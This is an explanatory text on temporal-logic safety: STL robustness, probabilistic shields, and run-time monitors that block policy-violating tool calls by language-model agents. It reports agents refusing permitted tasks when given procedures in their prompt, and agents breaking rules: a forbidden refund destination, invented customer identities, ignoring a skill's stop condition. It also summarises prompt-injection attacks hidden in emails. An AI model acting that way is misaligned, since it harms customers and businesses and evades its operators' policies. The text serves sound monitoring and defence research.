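A trace either satisfies an LTL formula or violates it. A robot that must stay more than 5 metres from people satisfies the rule equally at 5.1 metres and at 50, although at 5.1 metres a small sensor error could hide a violation. Engineers who work with distances, temperatures or money therefore often want to know how close the system came to breaking the rule. If the environment behaves partly at random, there may be no controller that can rule out a violation, so engineers ask how likely one is.

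### Signal temporal logic and its robustness value

Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces propositions with comparisons such as d > 5, where d is a distance in metres. Its temporal operators can have a time window, so F[0,3] φ means that φ holds at some moment within the next three seconds. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025) traces the logic to a 2004 paper by Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic, who designed it for quantities that change continuously. The examples below use one reading per second.

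An STL formula also has a *robustness value* on each trace, which is the signed margin by which the trace meets or misses the formula. Fainekos and Pappas proposed such values for a related logic in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*. For STL, the calculation starts from the comparisons in the formula and works outwards, using rules set out in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020).

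| Formula | Robustness value at time *t* |
|---|---|
| x > c | x − c at time *t* |
| ¬φ | the value of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ ∧ ψ | the lower of the two values |
| φ ∨ ψ | the higher of the two values |
| G[a,b] φ | the lowest value of φ from *t* + a to *t* + b |
| F[a,b] φ | the highest value of φ from *t* + a to *t* + b |

If the rule is "the distance is always above 5" and the readings are 9, 7 and 6, the margins are 4, 2 and 1. G takes the lowest margin, so the robustness value is 1.

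A deadline uses F instead. Suppose the robot must come within 2 metres of its charger within three seconds. This is F[0,3](r < 2), where r is the distance to the charger. If the readings are 8, 5, 3 and 1.5, the margins are −6, −3, −1 and 0.5. The value is the highest margin, 0.5, so the robot meets the deadline with half a metre to spare. A slower robot with readings of 8, 6, 4 and 2.5 has a value of −0.5 and breaks the rule, even if it reaches the charger one second later.

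These values measure distance, not lateness. The faster robot arrived at the last permitted reading, so a one-second delay would have made it fail. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) therefore defines margins in time as well as in space.

The shop can use the same method for money. If the rule is that the refund account must stay above zero and its lowest balance today was £120, the margin is £120. The approval rule has no comparable margin, because an approval either has arrived or has not. When rules use different units, the engineer has to rescale the margins before combining them. Otherwise, a robot that keeps 1 metre more than the required distance and 30 percentage points more than the required battery charge gets a combined value of 1, although metres and percentages are not comparable.

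### What a positive margin protects against

The trace satisfies the rule if the value is positive and violates it if the value is negative. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) points out that a value of zero does not determine whether the trace satisfies the rule. For example, a reading of exactly 5 gives the value 0 for both "above 5" and "at least 5", but it satisfies only "at least 5".

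With a margin of 1, the verdict is correct as long as every reading is off by less than 1 metre. The real room for error may be larger. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) cites a theorem that the computed value never exceeds the true distance to a change of verdict. For example, no error could make "d > 5 or d ≤ 5" false, because it is true of every trace, but its computed value at a reading of 6 is only 1.

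The margin applies only to the verdict on one recorded trace, at the moments when the robot took a reading. The robot may have come closer than 5 metres between two readings, and it may do so at the next one, since the readings are falling (9, 7, 6). The margin also doesn't apply to a run on a wet floor, where a slight loss of grip could change the robot's path by much more than 1 metre. *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) distinguishes the margin, which it calls the "STL satisfaction value", from "robustness", which it reserves for a system's tolerance of deviations from normal conditions.

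### Rules that tolerate a small risk

A shield like the one for the water tank blocks any action after which the environment could force a violation. In a random environment, it blocks the action even if a violation is very unlikely. A freak gust can hit a delivery drone on any flight, so a shield that blocks every action that could lead to a crash may keep the drone on the ground.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, measured this effect in a simulated corridor with slippery cells and a pit. An absolute shield let an agent trained only for reward carry out 2% of its choices.

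The usual model for such problems is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state and, for each state and action, the probability of every possible next state. A *policy* is the agent's complete plan, which gives its choice of action after every possible history and may itself include randomness. An MDP and a policy together determine how likely any event is, so the engineer can require

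Pr(a bad state is ever reached) ≤ ν

where ν (the Greek letter nu) is the highest acceptable risk. Any safety rule in LTL fits this form, because the bad states can be those in which the specification automaton has registered a violation.

The limit applies to whole runs. If a run is one refund case and the shop accepts a probability of ν = 0.01 of paying a fraudulent claim, an agent that handles 1,000 cases a day can pay ten fraudulent claims a day on average and still meet the requirement.

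### Limiting risk one step at a time

Probabilistic shields commonly compare each action with the safest one available. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020), for example, the shield looks a limited number of steps ahead and blocks an action if its risk exceeds that of the safest action by more than a threshold. Heck and colleagues show that such a shield does not limit the total risk.

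One of their examples works like a drone delivery in three stages. In each of the first two stages, the drone can take a shortcut with a 10% chance of crashing or a longer route with no risk. The last stage has only one route, with a 10% risk. The limit on the risk of a crash over the whole delivery is 20%.

| Shortcuts taken | Total risk |
|---|---|
| none | 10% |
| one, in either stage | 1 − 0.9² = 19% |
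| both | 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% |

The drone can take one shortcut and stay within the risk limit, but not two. In both stages, the shortcut raises the lowest achievable risk for the rest of the flight from 10% to 19%, so a shield that compares only these two figures has to allow both shortcuts or neither. If it allows both, the drone can exceed the limit, and if it allows neither, it blocks an acceptable shortcut. To allow exactly one, the shield has to keep a record of whether the drone took the shortcut in the first stage.

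### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Memory solves the drone's problem but not the general one. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with only five states in which no shield can both

- keep the risk within the limit for every policy, and
- leave every policy that already meets the limit unchanged.

In their example, the limit is 0.5. Chance sends the agent left or right with equal probability. On each side, the agent can choose a safe action or a risky one that is certain to lead to the bad state.

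| Choice on the left | Choice on the right | Total risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 0 | yes |
| risky | safe | 0.5 | yes |
| safe | risky | 0.5 | yes |
| risky | risky | 1 | no |

Suppose the agent goes left and chooses the risky action. If its policy would have chosen the safe action on the right, the shield must not interfere. If its policy would have chosen the risky action there too, the shield must interfere on at least one side. The shield cannot distinguish these policies because it observes only the current run, in which the agent never goes right.

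Blocking the risky action on either the left or the right therefore rules out the acceptable policy that takes a risk only on that side. If the shield blocks neither action, an agent that takes both risks reaches the bad state every time.

The conflict disappears when the limit is zero, so absolute shields can have both properties. If no risk is allowed, a single dangerous action makes a policy unsafe, whatever the agent would have done elsewhere. The conflict would also disappear if the shield could inspect the agent's whole policy, but shields are meant to work without that.

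### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Heck and colleagues then build shields that give up part of one property. Two of these shields calculate the total risk from the choices made so far, but differ in what they assume about the choices not seen in the run.

The *optimistic* shield fills them in with the safest possible actions and blocks a choice only if the total would still exceed the limit. It never interferes with an acceptable policy. In the left–right example, however, it assumes on each side that the agent will act safely on the other, so it does not block an agent that takes the risky action on both.

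The *pessimistic* shield fills the gaps with the most dangerous actions. It always keeps the risk within the limit, but in the left–right example it blocks both risky actions. It can become less restrictive during a run. If the drone takes the longer route in the first stage, its total risk cannot exceed 19%, so the shield then allows the shortcut in the second stage.

Suppose a randomised policy has the drone take the first shortcut with probability one half. The optimistic shield allows this because the total risk would be 14.5% if the drone made the safest choice in the second stage. The pessimistic shield blocks it because the total would be 23.05% if the drone took the second shortcut.

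A *saturated* shield keeps the risk within the limit and cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. The left–right example has many such shields. One allows the risky action only on the left, and another only on the right. A third allows the agent to take each risk with probability one half, which gives a total of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. There is no mathematical reason to prefer one of these, so someone has to decide where a risk is most worth taking.

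Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists but have no general algorithm that produces a complete one. They build towards one step by step from a shield that allows only the safest actions. A program goes through a log of the agent's past choices, each stored with the history that led to it, and permits a choice only if the most dangerous policy the enlarged set allows would still meet the limit. The order matters because choices near the start of the log can use up the risk that later, more useful ones would need.

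The program can also learn while the agent is running, if it updates the shield only between runs. Updating during a run breaks the guarantee. In the left–right example, the program would immediately add the risky choice on whichever side the agent went, because the shield had not yet permitted anything on the other side. Each version of the shield is safe by itself, but an agent that takes both risks is never stopped.

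### How the shields performed

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on the corridor, two drone-delivery tasks and a power-management task. They ran each task with three types of agent (one greedy for reward, one trained to be cautious and one choosing at random) and three risk limits. The next table gives the results for the greedy agent in the smaller drone task, with a risk limit of 20%.

| Shield | Risk of reaching a bad state | Choices allowed | Limit guaranteed? |
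|---|---|---|---|
| none | 24.0% | all | no |
| absolute | 0% | 20.7% | yes |
| step-by-step | 24.0% | about all | no |
| optimistic | 24.2% | about all | no |
| pessimistic | 0% | 20.7% | yes |
| built from a log | 20.0% | 65.6% | yes |
| built between runs | 16.0% | 53.8% | yes |
| built from a log, without memory | 5.4% | 23.9% | yes |

The figures for the optimistic, pessimistic and between-runs shields come from simulation, so the optimistic shield's 24.2% is not a real increase over 24.0%. The pessimistic shield was no more useful than an absolute one here, and was rarely more useful in the other tests. The shield built from a log tripled the share of choices it allowed by using all of the permitted risk. With a limit of 1%, it had little risk to distribute and allowed only 21.8% of choices.

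The optimistic shield can fail badly. With a random agent in the corridor, the limit was 5%, but the agent reached a bad state in 73% of runs, almost exactly as often as without a shield. This agent's risk is spread over so many paths that each one is very unlikely. The risk counted along any one path therefore stays small, and the shield never adds up the risk across paths.

In the power-management task, the greedy agent had a 47.9% risk without a shield. The step-by-step shield blocked nothing, even when the limit was 1%. The shield built from a log kept the risk at 1.0% and allowed 79.2% of choices. The step-by-step shield has no guarantee, but it can still keep the risk below the limit. In the larger drone task, with a limit of 20%, the greedy agent's risk was 13.9% with this shield, which allowed 91.5% of its choices. The shield built from a log allowed 74.3%. The designer cannot rely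 on such a result without analysing the particular agent and task.

The new shields are practical to run. Those built from data needed less than 500 MB of extra memory. Even the slowest of these, which kept updating between runs, handled about 700 decisions per second. The shields built from logs used a million recorded steps, but in most tests they were nearly as permissive with 40,000. All the new shields require the exact probabilities of the MDP, which an engineer rarely has.

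### When the probabilities are uncertain

Probabilities estimated from data can be wrong. Suppose the agent has tried an action 20 times without an accident. A standard 95% confidence interval for the accident rate runs from 0 to about 17%. After 1,000 trials without an accident, the upper end falls to about 0.4%.

A shield can use the whole interval. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an action whose risk lies somewhere between 10% and 30% when the limit is 20%. A *robust* shield blocks the action because its risk may be 30%. A shield that is optimistic about the data allows it because the risk may be only 10%. (This optimism concerns unknown probabilities, whereas Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield knows the probabilities and is optimistic about the agent's other choices.)

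If a robust shield blocks an uncertain action, the agent collects no more data about that action, so the interval never narrows. Brorholt and colleagues study this trade-off by recomputing the shield while the agent learns. Their shield computes risk over a fixed number of steps from the current state and leaves out the risks already taken, so it does not bound the total risk of a run.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) does bound the total. Its method samples a simulator before training and uses the results to compute a set of possible values for each unknown probability. The shield must keep the risk within the limit for the worst values in these sets. The paper also proves that, up to an approximation error, an agent restricted by this shield can do as well as any policy that is safe under those worst values.

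This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because their shield receives more information. At each step, the agent must choose an action and divide its remaining *violation budget* among the possible next states. In the left–right example, the budget is 0.5. Before chance decides the side, the agent can assign a budget of 1 to the left and 0 to the right, because the average is 0.5. It may then take the risk only on the left. It can also do the reverse, but it cannot assign 1 to both sides. The shield therefore receives the agent's commitment for the branch that the run will not visit, which the other shields lack. An existing agent that outputs only actions would have to be modified to use such a shield.

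The limit ν bounds the risk when the agent runs, while the confidence level, 95% in the experiments, applies to the sampling. If the sampling were repeated many times, then in at least 95% of the repetitions the computed sets would contain all the true probabilities and the resulting shield would keep the risk below ν. The confidence level does not mean that 95% of runs are safe. If the samples are misleading, the guarantee fails for every run that uses the shield, and running the agent more often does not correct the error.

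The 5% chance of error also has to cover every transition in the model at once, so each interval must be wider than an ordinary 95% interval. No number of samples can prove that an unobserved transition is impossible, so the engineer has to know in advance which transitions can happen, or assume a minimum probability for those that can.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and *Pacman*, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. Agents with shields based on single estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required level of safety when samples were few, while those with robust shields met it throughout. With too little data, the sets were sometimes too wide for any shield to be built, and at small sample sizes the agents earned less. The measured safety rates come from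 only 15 test episodes per configuration, averaged over three training runs, so the main evidence for the method is the proof.

### Safe sets certified from data

Total risk is hard to control over a long run, so some methods certify a region instead. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that looks for a set of states from which some policy can keep the system inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. A shield then allows only actions calculated to be safe for staying in the set. The method assumes that the transition probabilities are a linear combination of known features of the state and action, with unknown coefficients that a program can estimate.

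Here ε is the risk over N steps, and η is the confidence in the certificate. A program that searches the data for a large safe set may find one that looks safe only by chance, so Hashimoto and colleagues use one batch of data to propose a set and an independent batch to test it. A set without the required property has at most a 1 − η chance of passing. This bound applies to each test separately, so with η = 0.95 and ten unsafe proposals, each tested on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 40%.

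The horizon N matters just as much. Hashimoto and colleagues write their training procedure for N = 1, so ε limits the risk of leaving the set at each step. If ε = 0.01, the chance of leaving at some point during 100 steps could be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and once the system is outside the set the guarantee no longer applies. Step-by-step shields fail because risk accumulates in the same way. For larger N, the shield cannot allow any marked action at every stage, because the certificate depends on choosing compatible later actions.

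Error rates for monitors need the same scrutiny. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) reports results at the 10% level in two versions, one calibrated for a randomly chosen time and the other for a whole episode. If each episode lasts ten steps, a monitor that is wrong at 10% of steps could make a mistake in every episode, whereas a 10% limit for whole episodes would allow mistakes in only one episode out of ten.

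## Applying temporal rules to language-model agents that call tools

A shield needs a model of its environment, and nobody can list every message a customer might write to an AI agent that handles refunds. Developers therefore mostly use run-time monitors to enforce temporal rules on language-model agents. The language model can pay customers or change records only by calling *tools*, functions that the surrounding software provides, such as `issue_refund`. A monitor between the model and its tools can check each call before it runs.

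### How a rule becomes a gate

Xiao and colleagues' ContrAgent is a gate of this kind. They developed it from open-source code by Sponsio Labs, where Xiao and Liu work. Its rules are *contracts*, each with an assumption and a guarantee written in LTLf. The assumption may contain only propositions that the environment controls, while the guarantee may also contain those that the agent controls. A language model can draft the formulas from a policy document, and people inspect them before use. ContrAgent then checks the contracts without using a language model.

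Each formula corresponds to a finite automaton that reads the trace one action at a time. When the agent proposes a call, ContrAgent does the following.

1. It intercepts the call before the tool runs and works out which propositions the call would make true, including any that depend on counters.
2. It advances the assumption's automaton and the guarantee's automaton by one step.
3. If the call would permanently violate the guarantee, it blocks the call and removes it from the trace. Otherwise the tool runs.
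4. When the tool returns a result, it adds the result to the record of the same action and checks again before the agent reads it.

When the monitor blocks a call, the agent receives a message that names the contract, explains the problem and may suggest what to do first. A contract can also specify that the monitor should substitute a safer call or consult a person.

In practice, ContrAgent keeps the part of each formula that the trace still has to satisfy, rather than building the full automata. It rewrites this part after every action, so the computation needed for a check doesn't grow with the length of the conversation. But ContrAgent reports a violation only when the remaining formula simplifies to "false", so the report can come late. For example, no trace satisfies F p ∧ G ¬p, but if the agent makes no refund call, the formula stays unchanged and the monitor reports nothing until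 the session ends.

Contracts also share a weakness with the implication A → G. Once an assumption has permanently failed, nothing the agent does counts as a violation of the contract. The monitor can withhold a message or tool result that would break an assumption, but it cannot undo what the tool has already done. For a rule that must hold whatever happens, such as the approval rule, the shop should write a contract with no assumptions.

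Like other gates, ContrAgent cannot force the agent to act. If every refund must eventually be followed by a summary, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any missing summary at the end of the session and records a violation if the agent ignores the reminder. If the summary must be the agent's next action, ContrAgent rejects any other action.

### A $50 refund and a $42 limit

Xiao and colleagues illustrate the gate with a refund contract that has no assumption. If p is a refund call and a is an approval, the guarantee is

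(¬p U a) ∧ G(p → amount ≤ 42)

An approval must occur, no refund may come before it, and no refund may exceed $42. In the case shown in the table, the agent first proposes a $50 refund, then corrects itself in a continuation of the original example.

| Event | What the trace still has to satisfy | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| the case opens | the whole guarantee | none |
| an approval arrives | G(p → amount ≤ 42) | none |
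| the agent proposes a refund of $50 | false | block the call and restore the previous formula |
| the agent proposes a refund of $42 | G(p → amount ≤ 42) | run the call |

No money moves in the third row, because the check comes before the tool runs.

This contract limits each call separately, so it would allow two refunds of $25. To cap the total, the contract would need a counter. With U, ContrAgent would also count a case that closes without an approval as a violation by the agent, even if the agent paid nobody. Using W instead avoids this.

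The guarantee also depends on how *a* is defined. In another of the paper's examples, a refund is allowed only after a call to a policy-checking tool. The agent makes that call itself, so the gate ensures only that the check took place. To require a favourable answer, the contract has to test the tool's result.

### Safety and task completion in live tests

SOPBench is a benchmark of customer-service procedures in seven fields, including banking, healthcare and hotels. Each procedure permits some tasks and forbids others. Xiao and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent on 40 tasks in each field and averaged the results over three trials.

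| Set-up | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
| procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| second language model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

Putting the procedure in the prompt made the agent much safer, but it then refused many tasks that the procedure permitted. The agent completed 87% of permitted tasks when the procedure had one or two constraints, but only 18% when it had ten or more. With ContrAgent, the agent completed at least 77% of permitted tasks at every level of complexity.

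In a repeat of the test with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, safety with prompting fell from 94% to 45%. Safety with ContrAgent stayed at 98% because the check does not depend on the agent's model. Task completion, which does depend on the model, fell from 90% to 68%. Even the stronger model did not always use the gate's explanations. In healthcare, some permitted tasks failed because the agent did not try again after a block, although it was free to.

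Xiao and colleagues compiled their contracts from the structured procedures that SOPBench supplies, so they avoided much of the difficulty a shop would face in translating a written policy. The same contracts did less well on recorded runs than in the live test. They caught about 75% of 5,435 violations by 23 models, and only 55% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Correcting the most influential proposition barely changed the overall rate, so the researchers attribute the misses to rules that the contracts lack. The 98% from the live test may not carry over to other agents and tasks. False alarms were rare, at under 1% of safe runs for 19 of the 23 models.

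### Auditing recorded runs

AgentDojo tests *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs of 22 models and checked each call up to the first block. Their contracts block a call with outside effects if its target, such as the recipient of a payment, came from a tool's output and is not among the task's legitimate targets. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 18.0% to 5.3%, with a false-positive rate of 0.8%. Most of the remaining attacks involved no harmful tool call to block, and the others used calls that looked legitimate.

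A replay cannot show how an agent would have reacted to a block, so the researchers counted an attack as stopped at its first block. They also took the legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a shop would not have for a new customer's request. The 5.3% is therefore probably better than a live system would achieve.

The contracts can also measure how agents reach their results. The customer-service benchmark τ²-bench scores only the final state of a database, so Xiao and colleagues checked 4,464 runs against 37 rules from the benchmark's policy documents. Claude 3.7 reached the right outcome in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the field, but it never completed any task all four times without breaking a rule.

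Most of that gap comes from one rule, which forbids the agent from writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 broke it in between 97% and 99% of its successful runs. Without this rule, the share of tasks completed four times with no violation rises from zero to between 19% and 59%. Other violations are more worrying. In 46% of its successful telecoms runs, OpenAI's o4-mini took an action before looking up the customer's data usage.

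### Checking calls during generation

ContrAgent waits until the model has finished writing a call, but Agent-C, described in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), can intervene while the model is still writing it. A language model produces text in small units called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. When these probabilities are accessible, as with open-weight models, Agent-C can discard a call that breaks a rule, go back to where the call began and have the model generate a different one. Commercial providers do not reveal all the probabilities, so with their models Agent-C rejects the call and sends the whole prompt again. Going back worked better when the small open model Qwen3-8B was tested on retail tasks. The model completed 42.1% of tasks within the rules, compared with 36.5% for prompting again, and used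 40% fewer output tokens.

Agent-C's rules use forms such as Before and After instead of LTL operators. They can compare the arguments of different calls, check earlier results and look up current facts in a database. One rule allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. In one test, a user asked for a refund to a different account, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply although its instructions forbade this. With Agent-C, the model refused and passed the case to a person. ContrAgent's audit of τ²-bench left out rules that need facts from the database.

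For each proposed call, Agent-C translates the rules and the trace into first-order logic. A solver then checks whether the trace, with the new call added, has any continuation that satisfies the rules. Agent-C rejects the call unless the solver confirms that one exists. Kamath and colleagues prove that the trace still has such a continuation after every call Agent-C accepts. A session can still end with an unmet obligation, such as a missing summary, but Agent-C then marks the session as ending in an error.

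The evaluation of Agent-C used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Each cell shows the result without Agent-C, then with it.

| Model and field | Runs that followed the rules | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
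| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

The 100% for rules that forbid calls follows from the proof, so the last column is more informative. Completion rose in every case, partly because this column counts a task as failed if the agent breaks a rule to complete it. But Agent-C also increased the average time for an ordinary task, from 333 to 480 seconds with Qwen3-32B.

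Some of the benchmark's rules require the user's explicit consent before a change. The researchers gave the agent an extra tool, `action_confirmed`, to record this consent so that the solver could check for it. Because the agent calls the tool itself, the gate can guarantee only that the agent recorded consent before making the change, not that the user gave it.

### Rules about particular orders and files

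In LTL, tying an approval to a particular order requires separate propositions for every order. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor whose rules can contain a variable, so the shop could require an approval for order x before any refund for order x, whatever x is. Agent-C's rules can also tie an approval to an order by comparing arguments.

VIGIL is for agents that use skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts, often from other companies. A skill usually comes with written rules, and a language model drafts formal versions of them. The drafts may use only the actions, argument names and values that occur in the run. Six temporal forms cover common cases such as prohibitions, preconditions and required responses.

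VIGIL turns the trace into a list of facts and uses a solver to test whether they contradict each rule, with one query per rule. If they do, the solver also returns a minimal set of conflicting conditions, which identifies the call responsible. VIGIL treats any event missing from the list as one that did not happen, so its verdicts are reliable only if the record of the agent's actions is complete.

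On 152 recorded runs, VIGIL caught 69 of 72 violations and wrongly flagged 8 of 80 harmless runs. A language model that judged the whole trace caught 48 violations and flagged 5 harmless runs. AgentSpec, an earlier rule system that makes its decision when the agent proposes a particular action, caught 34 and flagged 12. Some of VIGIL's false alarms came from drafting mistakes. In one case, the written rule covered only bulk changes to a calendar, but the formal version omitted "bulk", so VIGIL flagged a change to a single event.

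Li and colleagues also ran VIGIL on 216 executions of published skills. It raised 44 alerts, and they confirmed 34 as violations. One skill from the software company Databricks requires the agent to stop if a command-line program is missing or out of date, but the agent continued after its version check failed.

The three systems differ in the access they need and in what their tests measured.

| System | What its rules can refer to | Access it needs | What the tests measured |
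|---|---|---|---|
| ContrAgent | order of calls, arguments, results, counters | tool calls and their results | safety and completion in live runs, detection in recorded ones |
| Agent-C | order of calls, links between arguments, earlier results, database facts | tool calls and database queries, plus token probabilities for going back | compliance and completion in live runs |
| VIGIL | order of calls, links between arguments, results | a complete record of actions | detection in recorded runs |

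VIGIL's results do not show whether an agent could still finish its work after a block.

### Does blocking unsafe calls produce safe results?

The tests of ContrAgent and Agent-C suggest that a gate reduces task completion little, if at all. Dantas and colleagues are more pessimistic in their review. They highlight a study in which a verifier blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. They argue that blocking individual actions is not enough, because a blocked agent looks for another unsafe route.

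The study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), tested two fairly small open models on τ-bench. The language model that chose the actions also judged them, using a different prompt, so the verifier was not a logical monitor. The next table compares an agent that acts directly with one that also has a planning stage and a verifier given the safety rules.

| Model and field | Safe and correct without the verifier | Safe and correct with the verifier |
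|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The rates of safe and correct completion (SSR) were already very low without blocking, and adding the verifier did not lower any of them. These figures do not support the claim in the review's summary table that "Enforcement reduces SSR", but they do show that this verifier failed to make the agents safe.

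Most failures involved identifiers the agent had invented, such as customer or order numbers. GPT-OSS-20B used them in 93.7% of retail runs. In one run, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent made up a name and postcode, and the tool accepted them. Sah and colleagues found that a verifier working only from text has difficulty tracking where an identifier came from. They recommend a program that rejects any identifier the agent did not retrieve in an earlier step. Their verifier also let a call through after three rejections in a row, but this happened in fewer than 1.5% of the runs with a verifier.

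Agent-C did far better on the same benchmark, but the two studies' results already differed before any enforcement. Kamath and colleagues counted 25.5% of Qwen3-32B's unprotected retail runs as complete and compliant, while Sah and colleagues counted none of GPT-OSS-20B's. The studies used different standards as well as different models. Sah and colleagues counted any invented identifier as a violation in their audit. Kamath and colleagues scored runs against the policies they had encoded, one of which requires that the order belong to the customer whose identity the agent looked up. An invented identity may therefore break the audit's rule without breaking Agent-C's.

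The agent's ability also matters. Sah and colleagues report that agents rarely recovered after a block, with success rates between 21% and almost zero. But these agents rarely succeeded even without a block. Runs in which the verifier rejected something and no tool returned an error reached the right outcome 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither problem. Stronger models may recover more often. The verifier also added computation, since the agents with planning and verification used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

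Blocking can even raise task completion if the tools themselves do not enforce the policy. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied the airline tasks in τ²-bench, where a tool will cancel a booking even if the policy forbids it. The final database is then wrong, and the agent gets no error message. Four simple programs that checked calls before they ran raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test. In the retail tasks, where the tools already reject forbidden changes, the checks added little.

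Almost all of the gain for GPT-4o mini came from one check, on cancellations, which was right every time it blocked a call, while another check was right only 5% of the time. A shop therefore has to measure how often each rule blocks legitimate work, especially if it borrows general rules. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study of recorded runs in which generic temporal rules raised alarms in 29.3% of harmless cases.

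Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the verifier-tax finding as "Very Low", the bottom of their four-point scale. They give the same rating to the claim that temporal rules achieve 100% compliance in closed domains, which rests on Agent-C and AgentSpec. They mark both claims down because the evidence comes from one or two studies, with narrow tasks and limited testing. The rating means that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures, so neither the 5% nor the 100% is a good forecast for a new refund agent.

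### What the gate guarantees

A gate can guarantee that no call to the tools it covers breaks a safety rule, provided every such call passes through it and it evaluates the propositions correctly. For the refund agent, this could mean that `issue_refund` never runs without a recorded approval or for more than $42. The guarantee holds however the language model behaves, even if a customer has manipulated it.

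The guarantee does not extend to what the agent tells people. An agent could make no forbidden calls and still promise a refund that it will never issue. ContrAgent can search the agent's text for patterns, but this cannot establish whether an explanation is misleading. Xiao and colleagues ran into this limit on R-Judge, a collection of recorded agent conversations, where their contracts identified 87% of the unsafe ones. The conversations they missed were unsafe because of what the text meant, which the tool calls did not reveal.

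The guarantee also does not cover effects that no proposition records. One of the violations that VIGIL missed happened inside a script that created an archive and immediately deleted the original file. The rule required an integrity check between the two steps, but the trace recorded only that the agent had run a script.

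## Checking the model and the sensors behind the proof

A trace can be wrong as well as incomplete. Suppose a warehouse robot follows the rule G(obstacle → stop), but its camera misses a crate. The trace then records `obstacle` as false, so the robot satisfies the formula while driving into the crate. The proof that its controller follows the rule may still be correct, because it covers only propositions and a model. The fault is in the software that turns camera images into propositions.

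### What must be true outside the proof

A proof about a controller carries over to the real system if the software sets each proposition correctly, the abstraction allows everything the environment can do, each command has its intended effect, and the model includes every way the controller can act. A shop that uses an AI refund agent can test these four conditions as follows.

| Condition | Test | Sign of failure |
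|---|---|---|
| the software records approvals correctly | compare a sample of cases with the managers' own records | an approval that appears in only one of the two |
| the abstraction allows everything customers, managers and the bank can do | replay past cases through it, and stage unusual ones | an event it rules out, such as a manager withdrawing an approval |
| a refund call makes the bank pay once | match each call with a debit on the bank statement | a call with no debit, or with two |
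| the agent cannot pay by any other route | match each debit with a call, and try to pay someone without calling `issue_refund` | a debit with no call |

If the software fails to record a manager's approval, the shop finds out because the customer waits and complains. But if it records an approval that no manager gave, the customer gets the money and has no reason to complain, so the shop may find out only from an audit.

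Replaying past cases is a kind of *falsification*, a search for a counterexample. A single event that the abstraction forbids refutes it, but as Manganaris and colleagues note, a search that finds nothing does not prove correctness. For example, the logs may not include a day when the bank's system went down.

A single refund call can refund the customer twice if the bank's reply gets lost and the payment software sends the request again. The agent's trace contains only one call, so it still satisfies a rule of one refund per case.

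The last condition is the hardest to test because the shop has to look for routes that nobody has thought of. The shop can start by looking for their effects. Any cash refund leaves the bank account, whichever tool the agent used, so an unexplained debit reveals a route the shop missed. Gift cards and store credit don't appear on the bank statement, so the shop has to check the records for those too.

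### How small errors add up

Suppose the robot's detector misses an obstacle with probability 0.001 at each step, independently of the other steps, and an obstacle is always present. The probability of at least one miss in 10,000 steps is

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.99995

At ten steps per second, 10,000 steps take less than 17 minutes. Over those steps, the detector, which is right 99.9% of the time, will miss ten obstacles on average. To keep the probability of any miss below 1%, the engineer would need a detector that misses about one obstacle in a million.

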